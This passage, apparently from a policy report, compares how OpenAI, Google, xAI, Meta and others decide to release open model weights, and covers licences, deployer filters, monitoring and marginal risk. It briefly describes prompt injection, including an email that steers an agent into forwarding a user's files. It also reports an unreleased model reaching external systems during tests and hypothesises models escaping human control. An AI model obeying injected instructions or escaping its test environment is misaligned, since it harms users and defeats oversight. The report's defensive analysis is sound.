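None of these arguments holds for weights that anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI also requires strong security around the weights of a High model, which would be pointless if it then published them. OpenAI does not state a rule against releasing the weights of a High model, but it is hard to see how such a model could meet its requirements for release unless OpenAI finds a safeguard that survives retraining.

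OpenAI has applied the framework to one major open release, gpt-oss, its first open language model since GPT-2, according to Fortune (2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the planned release in March 2025. The heise online article *OpenAI publishes new open models* reports that OpenAI postponed the release indefinitely in July because of safety concerns. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August.

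The ordinary version of the larger model stayed below OpenAI's indicative thresholds for High in all three of the framework's categories. The versions fine-tuned for biology and hacking did not reach High either, and Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to release. The delay shows that safety concerns could postpone a launch, but it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would have done if the results had been bad.

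Because gpt-oss stayed below High, OpenAI did not have to show that any safeguard would hold after release. It called its safety document a model card instead of a system card because other people would build and maintain the systems around the model, and it warned that some of them would need to add protections that OpenAI's own products already have. OpenAI used the same threshold for gpt-oss as for its hosted models but supplied fewer safeguards. The framework allows this because it requires strong safeguards only at High and above.

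### Why a successor to gpt-oss would be harder to release

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that the larger gpt-oss model nearly matched o4-mini, a small closed model, on core reasoning tests at release. OpenAI's closed models have since moved well past the ceiling. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High in both biology and cybersecurity, including Luna, the cheapest and fastest. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human direction.

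In 2025, OpenAI could publish a model close to its small hosted one and stay under its own High threshold. If it published the weights of Luna today, it would be releasing a model it treats as High in biology and hacking. To stay under the threshold, a new open model would have to be considerably weaker than Luna in both fields, or lack those abilities for some other reason, such as filtered training data.

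Distilling a small model from a closed one would not automatically solve the problem. OpenAI normally requires no extra safety measures for a model distilled from one rated below High, unless it has reason to suspect a significant gain in ability. A model distilled from GPT-5.6 would not qualify for this exemption.

This may partly explain why gpt-oss seems to have no general-purpose successor, although OpenAI also has commercial reasons to keep good models closed. OpenAI listed no open-weight model among its launches between 22 September and 4 November 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* still used the larger gpt-oss model to measure the performance of the company's new chip.

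OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, has a gap that would matter for any future open-weight model. The framework covers harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence an election, and says such risks may be best addressed by monitoring after deployment, not by testing beforehand. OpenAI cannot monitor open weights, so it would need either a good test before release or some other way of limiting the risk. The framework says only in general terms that safeguards will take the method of release into account.

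In August 2026, OpenAI said it was preparing another version of its *Preparedness Framework* after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal tests (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

### Google's exception

Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models and keeps its more capable Gemini models closed. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google takes precautions.

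Google sets two conditions for releasing a model that reaches one of these levels for misuse. First, deployment safeguards must have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Second, Google must protect the weights to a recommended standard, decide that its existing protection is adequate, or judge that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

Google needs some exception of this kind to publish such a model, because it cannot protect weights from theft while giving them away. How much the exception permits depends on the first condition. Google's examples of deployment safeguards include safety training, monitoring, account moderation and checks on users' identity, but it warns that releasing weights may let people remove any safeguard. If Google applied the first condition strictly, a dangerous model would almost never qualify for open release.

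The framework can be read more loosely because Google decides what level of risk is acceptable and calls for safety measures proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". Google gives no method for comparing benefits with risks and sets no level of danger at which benefits stop counting. The exception covers even models that could fully automate the work of Google's own AI research teams, although Google recommends exceptional security for them and says that unrestricted access could be catastrophic. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed several of this version's changes but found that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

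The exception may never matter for Gemma models, because the framework probably does not apply to them. Google defines a frontier model partly as one whose general abilities come near or exceed those of other Google models. A Gemma model that is clearly weaker than Gemini falls outside this definition. Google says it "may" check whether a non-frontier model needs a full assessment, but does not commit to doing so.

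This means the scope of the framework changes as Google's closed models improve. Suppose Google's best closed model scores 60 on a test of dangerous biology this year and its best open model scores 40. Two years later, the closed model scores 90 and the open one 70. The open model is now more dangerous than the closed model that Google once had to assess, but it is still well behind the best closed model, so a full assessment could remain optional. Google could avoid this by applying the framework to any model that might reach a critical level, regardless of how capable its other models are.

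Google also does not say that it will fine-tune a model before publishing the weights. It tries to give models suitable software tools and computing power during tests, and it accepts that outsiders may work harder than its testers to bring out dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Meta have both committed to testing modified copies, which would be a natural extension of Google's approach.

### xAI and last year's Grok

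xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft policy in February 2025. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) was meant for future models that the company had not yet begun to develop, and xAI promised an update within three months. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) followed on 20 August, six months after the draft. It covered the "development, deployment, and release of AI models such as Grok", without the draft's restriction to future models.

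A few days later, xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5. BetaNews' *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source* reports that Musk called it the company's best model of the previous year and said Grok 3 would follow in about six months. His announcement gave the model's age but no risk rating. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical LessWrong post, xAI had only just published its first model card, so Grok 2 had launched in 2024 without one.

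Grok 2.5 was already old when its weights were released, and the release probably added little danger. Musk's promise to release Grok 3's weights is more revealing, because he gave an approximate date without making the release conditional on a test.

Old weights can also lack later corrections. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* notes that earlier versions of Grok produced hateful and conspiratorial answers, which prompted fixes. xAI can correct this behaviour for everyone on its own service by changing the system prompt, but people who run a downloaded copy write their own.

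xAI's current policy still seems to assume that the company runs the model. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) lists safety training, standing instructions and filters as its main safeguards against misuse. In an emergency, xAI may cut off users' accounts or temporarily shut the system down. Of these, only safety training comes with the weights. xAI says its safeguards will take the "release and distribution strategy" into account, but unlike OpenAI it does not name publishing weights as a reason for a new assessment.

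### The policies side by side

The table adds Meta for comparison.

| Developer and open model | Explicit clause on open weights | Tests on modified versions | Published rating of the open model | Distance from the best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Yes; release can trigger a review, and tests should include fine-tuning | Yes, for biology and hacking | Below High, including after fine-tuning | Close to o4-mini at release; far behind Astra now |
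| Google, Gemma | Yes; the benefits of open release can replace the security requirement | No commitment in the framework | The framework does not require one | Weaker than Gemini, by no fixed amount |
| xAI, Grok 2.5 | None apparent | None mentioned in the announcement | None in the announcement | About a year behind at release |
| Meta, Muse Spark Open | Yes, in the April 2026 framework; Meta commits to dangerous fine-tuning before release | None mentioned in the announcement | "Met the thresholds", without a rating before mitigations | Behind Muse Wonder |

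OpenAI is the only one of the four developers that has published a rating of a modified version of its open model. Its clause on fine-tuning is only a few words long, but its policy is credible because the company then ran the tests and reported the scores. Google's clause is more detailed, but it mainly permits the company to publish.

### What a lag can and cannot do

All four companies have released the weights of models weaker than their best ones. This lowers the risk at release because a less capable model usually gives attackers less help. With an older model, the company has also seen how customers tried to misuse it, and defenders have had time to get used to what it can do. Defenders can also use stronger hosted models to protect themselves.

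A lag measures how far a model is behind another model, not how dangerous it is. If a company's closed models first cross a danger threshold in month *t*, and the company always publishes weights *L* months later, its open models cross the same threshold in month *t* + *L*, so a longer lag only postpones the crossing.

OpenAI's ratings show how quickly this could happen. The company began treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025. If it released every model's weights after a year, it would have published ChatGPT Agent's in July 2026, and Astra's would be due around September 2027. OpenAI has no such rule, and its framework would presumably prevent both releases. A company that decided when to release weights by a model's age alone would have no such safeguard. In its 2026 framework, xAI says that frontier models working with suitable software can already give attackers meaningful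 help with finding targets and developing exploits. If xAI again releases the weights of its best model from the previous year, that model could have this ability.

A model may also lag much less in a particular dangerous field than it does in general ability. The biology-trained gpt-oss, for example, roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests, although o3 was the stronger model overall. A company that looks only at general scores could publish a model that is a year behind in coding but has caught up in virology.

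The length of the lag may also depend on commercial motives like Meta's. If competitors start publishing better weights, a company may shorten the lag to keep up, although doing so does not make the model safer. Özcan and colleagues therefore propose that developers base a model's openness on demonstrated safety rather than precedent or commercial pressure.

A lag between a model's launch and the release of its weights would still be useful as an extra margin if the model has passed a threshold test. The company would need to run that test shortly before publishing the weights, with current tools and fine-tuning methods, because a result from the original launch could be a year or two out of date.

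The value of the lag between a hosted model and a comparable downloadable one depends on how long defenders need. If a hosted model reveals a new class of software flaw and companies take six months to fix most of their programs, a twelve-month lag gives them enough time. If the model instead helps people make a pathogen, and better vaccines and detection would take ten years to develop, the same lag covers a tenth of that time. Google DeepMind makes a similar distinction in its security recommendations. It expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage from stolen hacking models, but warns that defences against some biological and chemical threats are hard to build.

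## Licences, deployers' safeguards and monitoring after release

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it depends largely on others to prevent harm. It can attach conditions to the licence, offer safety software to deployers, look for signs of misuse and help people defend themselves. These measures work reasonably well on companies with customers and a reputation to protect, but have little effect on someone who runs a private copy to hurt people.

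### Meta's licences

Meta has banned certain uses of its Llama models since Llama 2, but its other terms have changed several times. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a help page for developers, explains the Llama terms. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) describes the new licence for Muse Spark Open.

| Model | Notable terms |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | Users may not train another AI model on the outputs |
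| Llama 3.1 | Users may train other models on the outputs, but must start the new models' names with "Llama" |
| Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 | People and companies based in the EU get no rights to the multimodal models, which also handle images |
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without a list of banned uses |
| Muse Spark Open | Muse Model License, which bans military and critical-infrastructure uses |

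Meta tries to make its use policy binding on everyone who handles a Llama model. The policy is part of the contract in the *Llama 3.2 Community License*, and under the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), anyone who accesses or uses the model agrees to it. A company that passes on a Llama model or builds a product on it must include a copy of the licence. Someone who receives the model inside a finished product is exempt from the extra commercial terms for very large companies, but not from the use policy.

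A court might not enforce all of a licence's terms. A contract normally binds only those who accepted it, and a person who downloads a reposted copy may never have seen the terms. Copyright applies without any agreement, but whether it protects weights is unsettled, because they are produced by a training program rather than a human author.

The Llama policies ban using the models for crimes such as terrorism, and also for some lawful activities, including military work and the operation of critical infrastructure. Meta gives the example of an electric company, which may not use Llama to manage a city's grid but could use it for work unrelated to running the grid. Anyone whose intended use is banned, or who is unsure whether it is allowed, can write to Meta, which considers requests case by case.

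Bans like these mostly affect honest users. An electric company will have its lawyers read the policy and will comply with it. A group planning a biological attack already risks long prison sentences, so the prospect of breaching a contract is unlikely to deter it.

Under the Llama licences, Meta can end its agreement with someone who breaks the terms, and that person must then delete the model and stop using it. Users who follow the terms keep their rights, so Meta cannot use the licence to recall a model from them if it proves more dangerous than expected.

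Some developers release models without a use policy. Stanford CRFM (2024) listed several such models, including some under Apache 2.0 or the similarly permissive MIT licence. One developer advised against using its model with the public unless deployers added guardrails, but did not require this.

The most useful clause for safety in the Muse Model License may be its commercial restriction on hosting. Riley reports that a company selling Muse Spark Open as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta if it has earned more than $20 million in gross revenue over twelve months. Lambert had described the threshold as $20 million a month. On either account, the largest hosting firms probably have to negotiate with Meta, which could require filters, abuse monitoring and incident reports as conditions of an agreement. In its announcement, Meta mentions only "limited commercial terms" and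 does not say whether it asks hosts for any of these safeguards.

### Safety tools for deployers

Meta offers deployers several free tools for safeguarding a model. Llama Guard is a language model that labels requests and answers as safe or unsafe and identifies the type of danger. Prompt Guard, a much smaller program, checks for jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals, and for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document or web page that the model will read.

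LlamaFirewall combines checks on incoming text with an audit of the model's written reasoning. The audit can catch an agent that has started following a stranger's instructions, such as an email telling it to forward the user's files. Meta also uses LlamaFirewall in its own deployments, according to its 2026 framework. OpenAI has fine-tuned gpt-oss into a similar set of classifiers, gpt-oss-safeguard. These classifiers apply a written policy, so a deployer can change the rules without retraining them. Thinking Machines cites gpt-oss-safeguard as an example of a defence that open weights make possible.

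Suppose two companies build chemistry tutors on the same open model. One installs Meta's tools and keeps logs, and the other does neither. A user of each tutor asks how to make a nerve agent, disguising the request as part of a long story.

| Stage | Tutor with safeguards | Tutor without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | Prompt Guard checks it for tricks and Llama Guard checks its subject | It goes straight to the model |
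| The model responds | Refusal training may stop it | Refusal training may stop it |
| The answer is ready | Llama Guard checks it and the tutor can withhold it | The user receives it |
| Afterwards | The company can review the log and close the account | The company may never find out |

Suppose that Prompt Guard catches 70% of such requests, Llama Guard catches 80% of the requests and 80% of the harmful answers, and the model refuses 90% of the time. If the failures were independent, the share of attempts that succeed against the first tutor would be

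0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.12%.

Against the second tutor it would be 10%. The real difference would be smaller, because a disguise that works on one language model will often work on another. Attackers can also download Meta's tools and test wordings on them in private until one works.

Filters also block some honest users' questions. If the first tutor's filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of 100,000 ordinary questions a day, 500 go unanswered. Each check also adds a little cost and delay. A company that is losing students to a faster, more permissive competitor may decide to loosen the filter or turn it off, and the model's developer will usually not know.

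### Why developers delegate, and where it fails

Deployers know their users and setting better than the developer does. A hospital's poisons service has to discuss toxic doses in detail, while a homework app for children should probably avoid them, so a single refusal policy trained into the weights would suit one of them badly. The hospital can also check that its users are medical staff and correct the system when a doctor complains. Meta applies the same reasoning to privacy, and tells people who want to know how a Llama product protects sensitive data to ask the company that built it.

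This is a good argument for ordinary products, but malicious users who run the model themselves will not install safeguards against their own requests, and careless deployers may not install them either. How much this matters depends on how many dangerous users run the model themselves or use it through careless deployers.

Suppose that 1,000 people want to use a model for a serious attack. Of these, 900 have little skill and use whatever hosted product they find, and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. The other 100 are more capable, run private copies, and each have a 5% chance. Without deployers' safeguards, the expected number of successful attacks is

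900 × 0.001 + 100 × 0.05 = 5.9.

If every hosted product then installs filters that prevent 90% of the successes there, the total falls to 5.09. This is a reduction of only 14%, because private users account for most of the successes.

Deployers' safeguards could prevent a larger share of many everyday harms than of catastrophic attacks. If a companion app gives bad advice to distressed teenagers, nearly all of them are using a product that some company runs, and good filters could prevent most of the harm. These safeguards are therefore worth encouraging, but a developer shouldn't count on them to lower the residual risk of a catastrophic attack.

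### Breaches and enforcement

In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built ChatBIT, a tool intended for processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions, on an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Meta responded that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and contrary to its use policy. Özcan and colleagues cite the case as an example of how hard it is to enforce a licence, and conclude that access to the weights matters more than legal restrictions on their use.

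The ban did not prevent the project or reveal it. Outsiders learned about ChatBIT because the researchers described it in an academic paper, which a group that wanted secrecy would not have published. To enforce the licence, Meta would have needed a court with authority over Chinese military institutes. Even if Meta had won an order to delete the model, it could not have checked that every copy was gone.

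In the same month, Meta made Llama available to US national security agencies and their contractors, so whether the ban on military use applies depends partly on which country's military is using the model.

ChatBIT is weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because the model was small and already out of date, but it is better evidence about licences. If Meta's terms did not stop a known institution from writing openly about a banned use, they are unlikely to deter a group that works in secret.

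Private individuals are even harder to reach. Unsloth's page for its copy of Muse Spark Open gives a one-line command that downloads a compressed version and starts a chat on the user's machine. The page names the Muse licence, so an attentive user will know that terms apply. But the command installs no filter, and Meta receives no record of what the user types. Meta confirms that it cannot see the inputs or outputs of a downloaded Llama model unless someone shares them.

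If this user asked the model to help break into a water company's control system, the request would violate the ban on critical-infrastructure uses as well as the criminal law. Meta would probably learn of it only if the police seized the computer after an attack. Meta could then end the user's licence, but this would make no practical difference because the user would already be under arrest.

Meta has had more success against public copies. After the LLaMA leak in 2023, it sent takedown requests to websites that hosted the weights. Public copies are easier to act against because Meta can find them and send the host a legal notice, whereas it has no one to contact about misuse on a private computer.

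### What a developer can observe

Some information does reach a developer after release, though each source has gaps:

- Downloads: websites such as Hugging Face count them. The count does not show what people do with the model, how many of them share one copy, or how many got it from somewhere else.
- Modified versions: anyone can find and test the ones that people publish, including copies without refusals. Private ones stay hidden.
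- Hosts' reports: a hosting firm may see signs of abuse in its customers' requests. It may also have promised those customers privacy, or have little interest in telling the model's developer.
- Incidents: police, victims or journalists may trace an attack to a model, but text and computer code rarely show which model produced them.
- Outside research: anyone can study the weights and publish weaknesses. This helps to establish what the model can do, but not how often people misuse it.

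Meta lets users report technical faults in Llama on a public page, risky answers through a form, security flaws through its bug-reporting programme, and breaches of the use policy by email. These channels all depend on someone noticing a problem and wanting Meta to know about it, so Meta is unlikely to learn this way about a criminal who gets a useful answer from a private copy.

A developer could learn more by testing popular modified versions itself. For example, it could run its tests for dangerous abilities every month on the 50 most downloaded models that others have built from its weights. This would help with a danger METR raised in its review of gpt-oss, where a biology start-up extensively retrains an open model and publishes the result. The developer could not force the start-up to withdraw its model, but it could alert the start-up and the website hosting it. Meta does not commit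 to such tests in its 2026 framework, though it says it may re-evaluate certain models when it revises the framework.

### What the developers promise

Meta's stated interest in monitoring open models has become less specific. In its 2025 framework, Meta listed better "post-release monitoring of open source AI models" as a subject for future research. The corresponding item in 2026 is "post-deployment monitoring of models". The new wording could cover open models, but Meta could also satisfy it by improving abuse detection in its own assistant, which is a much easier problem.

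The other monitoring commitments in the 2026 framework also suit hosted models better. Meta promises to watch for malicious cyber activity "across our products", which leaves out private copies. For chemical and biological risks, it will keep checking after deployment whether its mitigations work. It can repeat its own tests on public weights, but it cannot see whether the refusals still work in private use.

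Meta's provisions on incidents are more relevant to open weights. Its response programme collects reports from inside and outside the company, and Meta will update a model's preparedness report if the model is involved in a major incident. When Meta assesses a new model's residual risk, it also considers incidents involving comparable models. An accident with Muse Spark Open could therefore influence the next release, even though Meta could no longer withdraw Muse Spark Open itself. For that to happen, somebody would have to connect the accident to the model and tell Meta.

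OpenAI acknowledged in the gpt-oss model card that it could not add safeguards or revoke access if attackers retrained the released model. This acknowledgement states the problem more clearly than Meta's does, but it is not a plan for monitoring.

Thinking Machines wants to do most of its monitoring before it publishes weights. It proposes widening access in stages, from a small group using an API to the general public and possibly to open weights. At each hosted stage, it can study misuse and revoke access. It would also give vetted defenders early access and let safety researchers examine the model's internal workings. It does not explain how it would monitor copies of the weights once they are public.

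This is the most promising of the three approaches, because the developer gathers evidence while it can still act on it. But Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or stopping, and plans to address this in a more detailed framework. The week of hosted access it planned for Inkling 2 Small also leaves little time to learn.

### Responding to a dangerous discovery

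Suppose that a month after a model's open release, a researcher discovers it can write working attacks on the records software used by 5,000 hospitals. The developer cannot disable the copies people have already downloaded, but it can still respond in several ways.

The developer could publish a corrected version that refuses to write the attack or is worse at it. Deployers who switch to this version make their services harder to misuse, but the old copies work as before. For example, Meta no longer offers Llama 3.1 70B through its own download process and recommends Llama 3.3 70B as a higher-performing replacement. People who have the older model can still use and share it under the licence.

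When a developer releases a corrected model, the correction doesn't automatically reach models that other people built from the original. A company that fine-tuned the old version on its own documents would have to fine-tune the new one and test the result. Volunteers who published a modified copy may never update it. Attackers could also compare the two versions to learn what the developer was worried about, much as they study software updates to find the flaws being fixed.

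The developer could ask hosts to remove the model. At launch, Meta listed seven platforms that ran Muse Spark Open for customers and four sites that offered the weights for download. If all eleven companies withdrew it, people without powerful computers would find it much harder to use. Those who already had a copy could still run it on their own or rented machines. Removing Muse Glimmer would achieve less because it runs on consumer hardware.

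Ending licences would not help much in this case, because most users have done nothing wrong. It could help against a hosting firm that knowingly served criminals, because the firm would have to delete its copies and the developer could sue if it refused. A criminal with a private copy would ignore a demand to delete it.

A warning doesn't change any copy of the model, but it gives hospitals a chance to protect themselves. Attackers can also learn from it where to look, so the developer should tell the software's maker privately before announcing the danger, as security researchers usually do when they find a flaw. Thinking Machines compares early access for defenders to this practice. With open weights, the private period may have to be short, because anyone else with the model could discover the same danger.

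Helping defenders can protect against misuse even of model copies the developer will never find. If a hospital repairs a flaw in its software, an attack that relies on that flaw fails whichever model wrote it. Under its 2026 framework, Meta will study whether a model with strong hacking skills benefits attackers or defenders more. It will also consider special access for major software companies and widely used open-source projects. Meta already has a programme for defenders who use Llama, and it has helped create tests such as AutoPatchBench, which measures how well AI systems repair software flaws. Thinking Machines plans to fund outside safety work through grants. It also notes that the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, had fine-tuned a model to find and fix flaws.

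The maker of the hospital software might use the open model to repair the flaw within days, but every hospital would then have to install the update. If 90% did so within a month, 500 would still be vulnerable to anyone with a copy of the model. The model's developer could then probably prevent more harm by paying technicians to update those hospitals' software than by releasing another version of the model.

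## Whether one developer's restraint matters when rivals release

A developer that withholds a dangerous model cannot stop a rival from publishing a similar one. Supporters of open release often argue from this in three steps:

- A comparable model is already public.
- Anyone who wants to misuse a model could use that one equally well.
- Another release therefore adds little harm, and withholding it only deprives honest users of its benefits.

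Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a release adds to what is already possible. The argument that one developer's restraint doesn't matter when rivals release is sometimes right. For example, a developer that withholds a slightly worse version of a popular model probably protects nobody. But each step of the argument can be wrong, and a series of releases that each add little risk can add a lot together.

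### Where the idea comes from

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what already exists, to make disputes about these models more productive. For example, one person might warn that a model can describe dangerous pathogens, and another might reply that the same facts are on the internet. To settle such a dispute, an analyst has to describe the threat, establish the existing risk and the existing defences, show what open models add, consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published misuse studies against these six steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

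Kapoor and colleagues also tried the method on two threats. They found that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, partly because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. But they found that open models added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images, because fine-tuned models made it easy for non-experts to produce images of a specific person. The researchers did not think the method was enough by itself to decide whether to release a model, since it doesn't weigh risks against benefits or account for unforeseen dangers.

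The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took up the idea five months later. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) compares open models with closed ones and with other technology. When considering a restriction, the government should also compare future models with weights already in circulation, because a restriction cannot recall those. But NTIA warns that distributing an unsafe system is not wise just because equally unsafe ones exist.

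In 2024, NTIA found that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear tasks than the internet did. For weapons risks, it therefore hardly mattered whether a developer compared its model with a search engine or with another model. Researchers have since measured large gains for novices who use AI in biology, so the two comparisons can now give very different answers.

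### Whether the models are comparable

Two models with similar general scores may differ in ability in a dangerous field, or on one kind of task within it. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

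GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro were further apart on a simulated company network than on the short tasks. A complete attack on the network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was behind the best closed models. Another developer with a model as good as GLM-5.2 could not justify releasing it by pointing to V4-Pro, even though the two models might look similar on the short tasks.

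The evidence in biology is also mixed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that gpt-oss and two Chinese open models performed comparably on tests of biological know-how, but the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored higher on some other biology tests.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a closed model is a poor baseline for an open release, because a closed model can still be withdrawn by its developer. AISI found that open models trailed closed ones on cyberattacks by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If a developer released an open model as capable as the best closed one, attackers would get those abilities without the closed model's safeguards, so it would be misleading to defend the release by saying that another company already offers the same abilities.

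Comparisons also go out of date. AISI published its results before it could test Moonshot's Kimi K3. K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, is far better at exploiting software flaws. A model that would have given attackers a lot of new help in August might have given them little after K3.1 Pro came out in November. Developers therefore need to repeat the comparison shortly before release, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

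### Whether attackers could use the other model equally well

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines when a company could lower its safeguards to a rival's level without increasing misuse. It lists three conditions, which also apply to open releases: attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together.

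Attackers may not know which model would help them most, since information about dangerous abilities is often not public. They may try a famous one, so a release by Meta could reach people who would never have found an equally capable model from a small start-up. Switching between open models is usually easy, but not if one runs on a desktop computer and the other needs a data centre. The condition least likely to hold is that a second model gives attackers nothing new, because models have different strengths that attackers can combine.

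A new model can also be cheaper. AISI found that, on tasks both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so the same budget would pay for about 45 times as many attempts with V4-Pro. Someone searching thousands of programs for flaws would benefit considerably from a cheaper model, even if it was no more capable.

Thinking Machines took some of this into account when it assessed Inkling. It called a finding that a model does not advance dangerous abilities "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling's image and audio handling, customisability or accessibility could make harmful abilities easier to use. Better language support could also make them easier to use. A model that is no better than its rivals in English but much better in Swahili could expose millions more people to convincing scams.

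Some risks grow with the number of models or users, regardless of what attackers choose. Williams and colleagues give the example of harmful health advice, which affects more people if more companies offer models that give it. Loss of control is similar. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

The problem with the claim that withholding a model "only loses benefits" is that those benefits may be as small as the risks. If attackers can easily switch to an existing model, most honest users can too. The case for release is strongest when a model is better than existing ones at useful work but no better at anything dangerous. A hospital legally barred from using Chinese models, for example, might gain a lot from an American one that gives attackers nothing new.

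### The ratchet objection

Even if every developer measures marginal risk correctly, the total can keep rising. Suppose the risk of some attack starts at 100 units and ten developers release models in turn. Each model raises the risk by 5% from the level the previous one left. Every developer can truthfully describe its own contribution as small, but the risk ends at

100 × 1.05^10 ≈ 163,

a rise of 63%. A rule that no release may add more than 10% would allow all ten releases. A rule that the total may not rise more than 20% above the original level would stop the fourth, which would bring the risk to about 122.

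*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* argues that developers must not base open releases on comparisons with earlier open releases, which it calls a slippery slope. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to a frog failing to notice slowly heating water. Petropoulos and colleagues similarly criticize OpenAI for comparing gpt-oss with existing models, which they call a moving target.

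Imprecise tests make the problem worse. If a study can detect only increases of 20% or more, it will probably find no significant difference for any of the ten models. Each developer could then report that it had found no added risk.

A fixed baseline prevents this, but it can also bar releases that add no risk. Suppose an eleventh developer has a model identical to the tenth's in every relevant respect, including price and abilities. Attackers would gain nothing from its release, but the 20% rule would still forbid it because the risk is already 63% above the original level. Honest users would lose any benefits the model offered.

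A fixed baseline shows how dangerous open models have become, while a current one shows what the next release would change. A developer could report both and ignore the fixed limit only if it had good evidence that its model would add almost no danger. In the example, this rule would stop the fourth release but allow an exact duplicate of a public model. Its one serious weakness is that the least careful developer still decides when everyone else may follow.

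The *International AI Safety Report* notes that risk can also fall between releases if society improves its defences. If defenders cut the risk by 5% after each of the ten releases, it would end at about 97.5, slightly below where it started. Such cuts are plausible for software flaws that companies can repair quickly, but much less so for new pathogens.

### Which baseline the frameworks use

Developers often don't make clear which baseline they use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that they are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

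Meta's framework includes existing AI models in the baseline for some comparisons and excludes them from others. In 2025, Meta did not say whether the "existing tools" in its "net new" test included other companies' models. In the 2026 version, Meta excludes general-purpose AI from that comparison and compares the cost and speed of cyberattacks with what would be feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". Both versions define an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models.

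Suppose 2% of novices can complete a step in making a biological weapon with the internet alone, 20% can with an existing open model, and 22% can with Meta's new one. The new model makes success eleven times as likely as it is with the internet alone. But an uplift study that follows Meta's definition would compare it with the existing open model and find a gain of only two percentage points, a difference most studies are too small to detect. The outcome would still be "net new", but Meta could conclude that the model did not contribute substantially to it.

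This inconsistency matters most for chemical and biological weapons, because Meta's scenarios for them do not specify a comparison without AI. Meta partly compensates by comparing models with human experts where possible, which is a more stable standard. It could remove the problem by including a control group without AI, as it did in its weapons study of Llama 3.1.

Other developers go further and say what they may do if a rival is less careful. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. They counted Meta among the six because of its 2025 "uniquely enable" test. The table shows the other five as of October 2025, but some have since revised their frameworks.

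| Developer | Provision | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May lower the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones | Confirm the facts rigorously, do not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic | May lower required safeguards if a rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
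| Google DeepMind | May adjust its security for weights if public models with similar abilities have weaker security | None specific to rivals |
| Microsoft | Considers uplift beyond current tools, including open-weight models | None specific to rivals |
| Amazon | Considers uplift beyond public research and existing tools, which might include AI models | None specific to rivals |

These provisions have a reasonable purpose, since expensive safeguards on a model may achieve little if a rival's similar model already gives attackers everything they need. The Frontier Model Forum likewise considers frameworks most valuable when a model offers more than existing tools do. But Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can accurately judge each other's abilities and safeguards, and note that commercial pressure could bias them towards the convenient answer.

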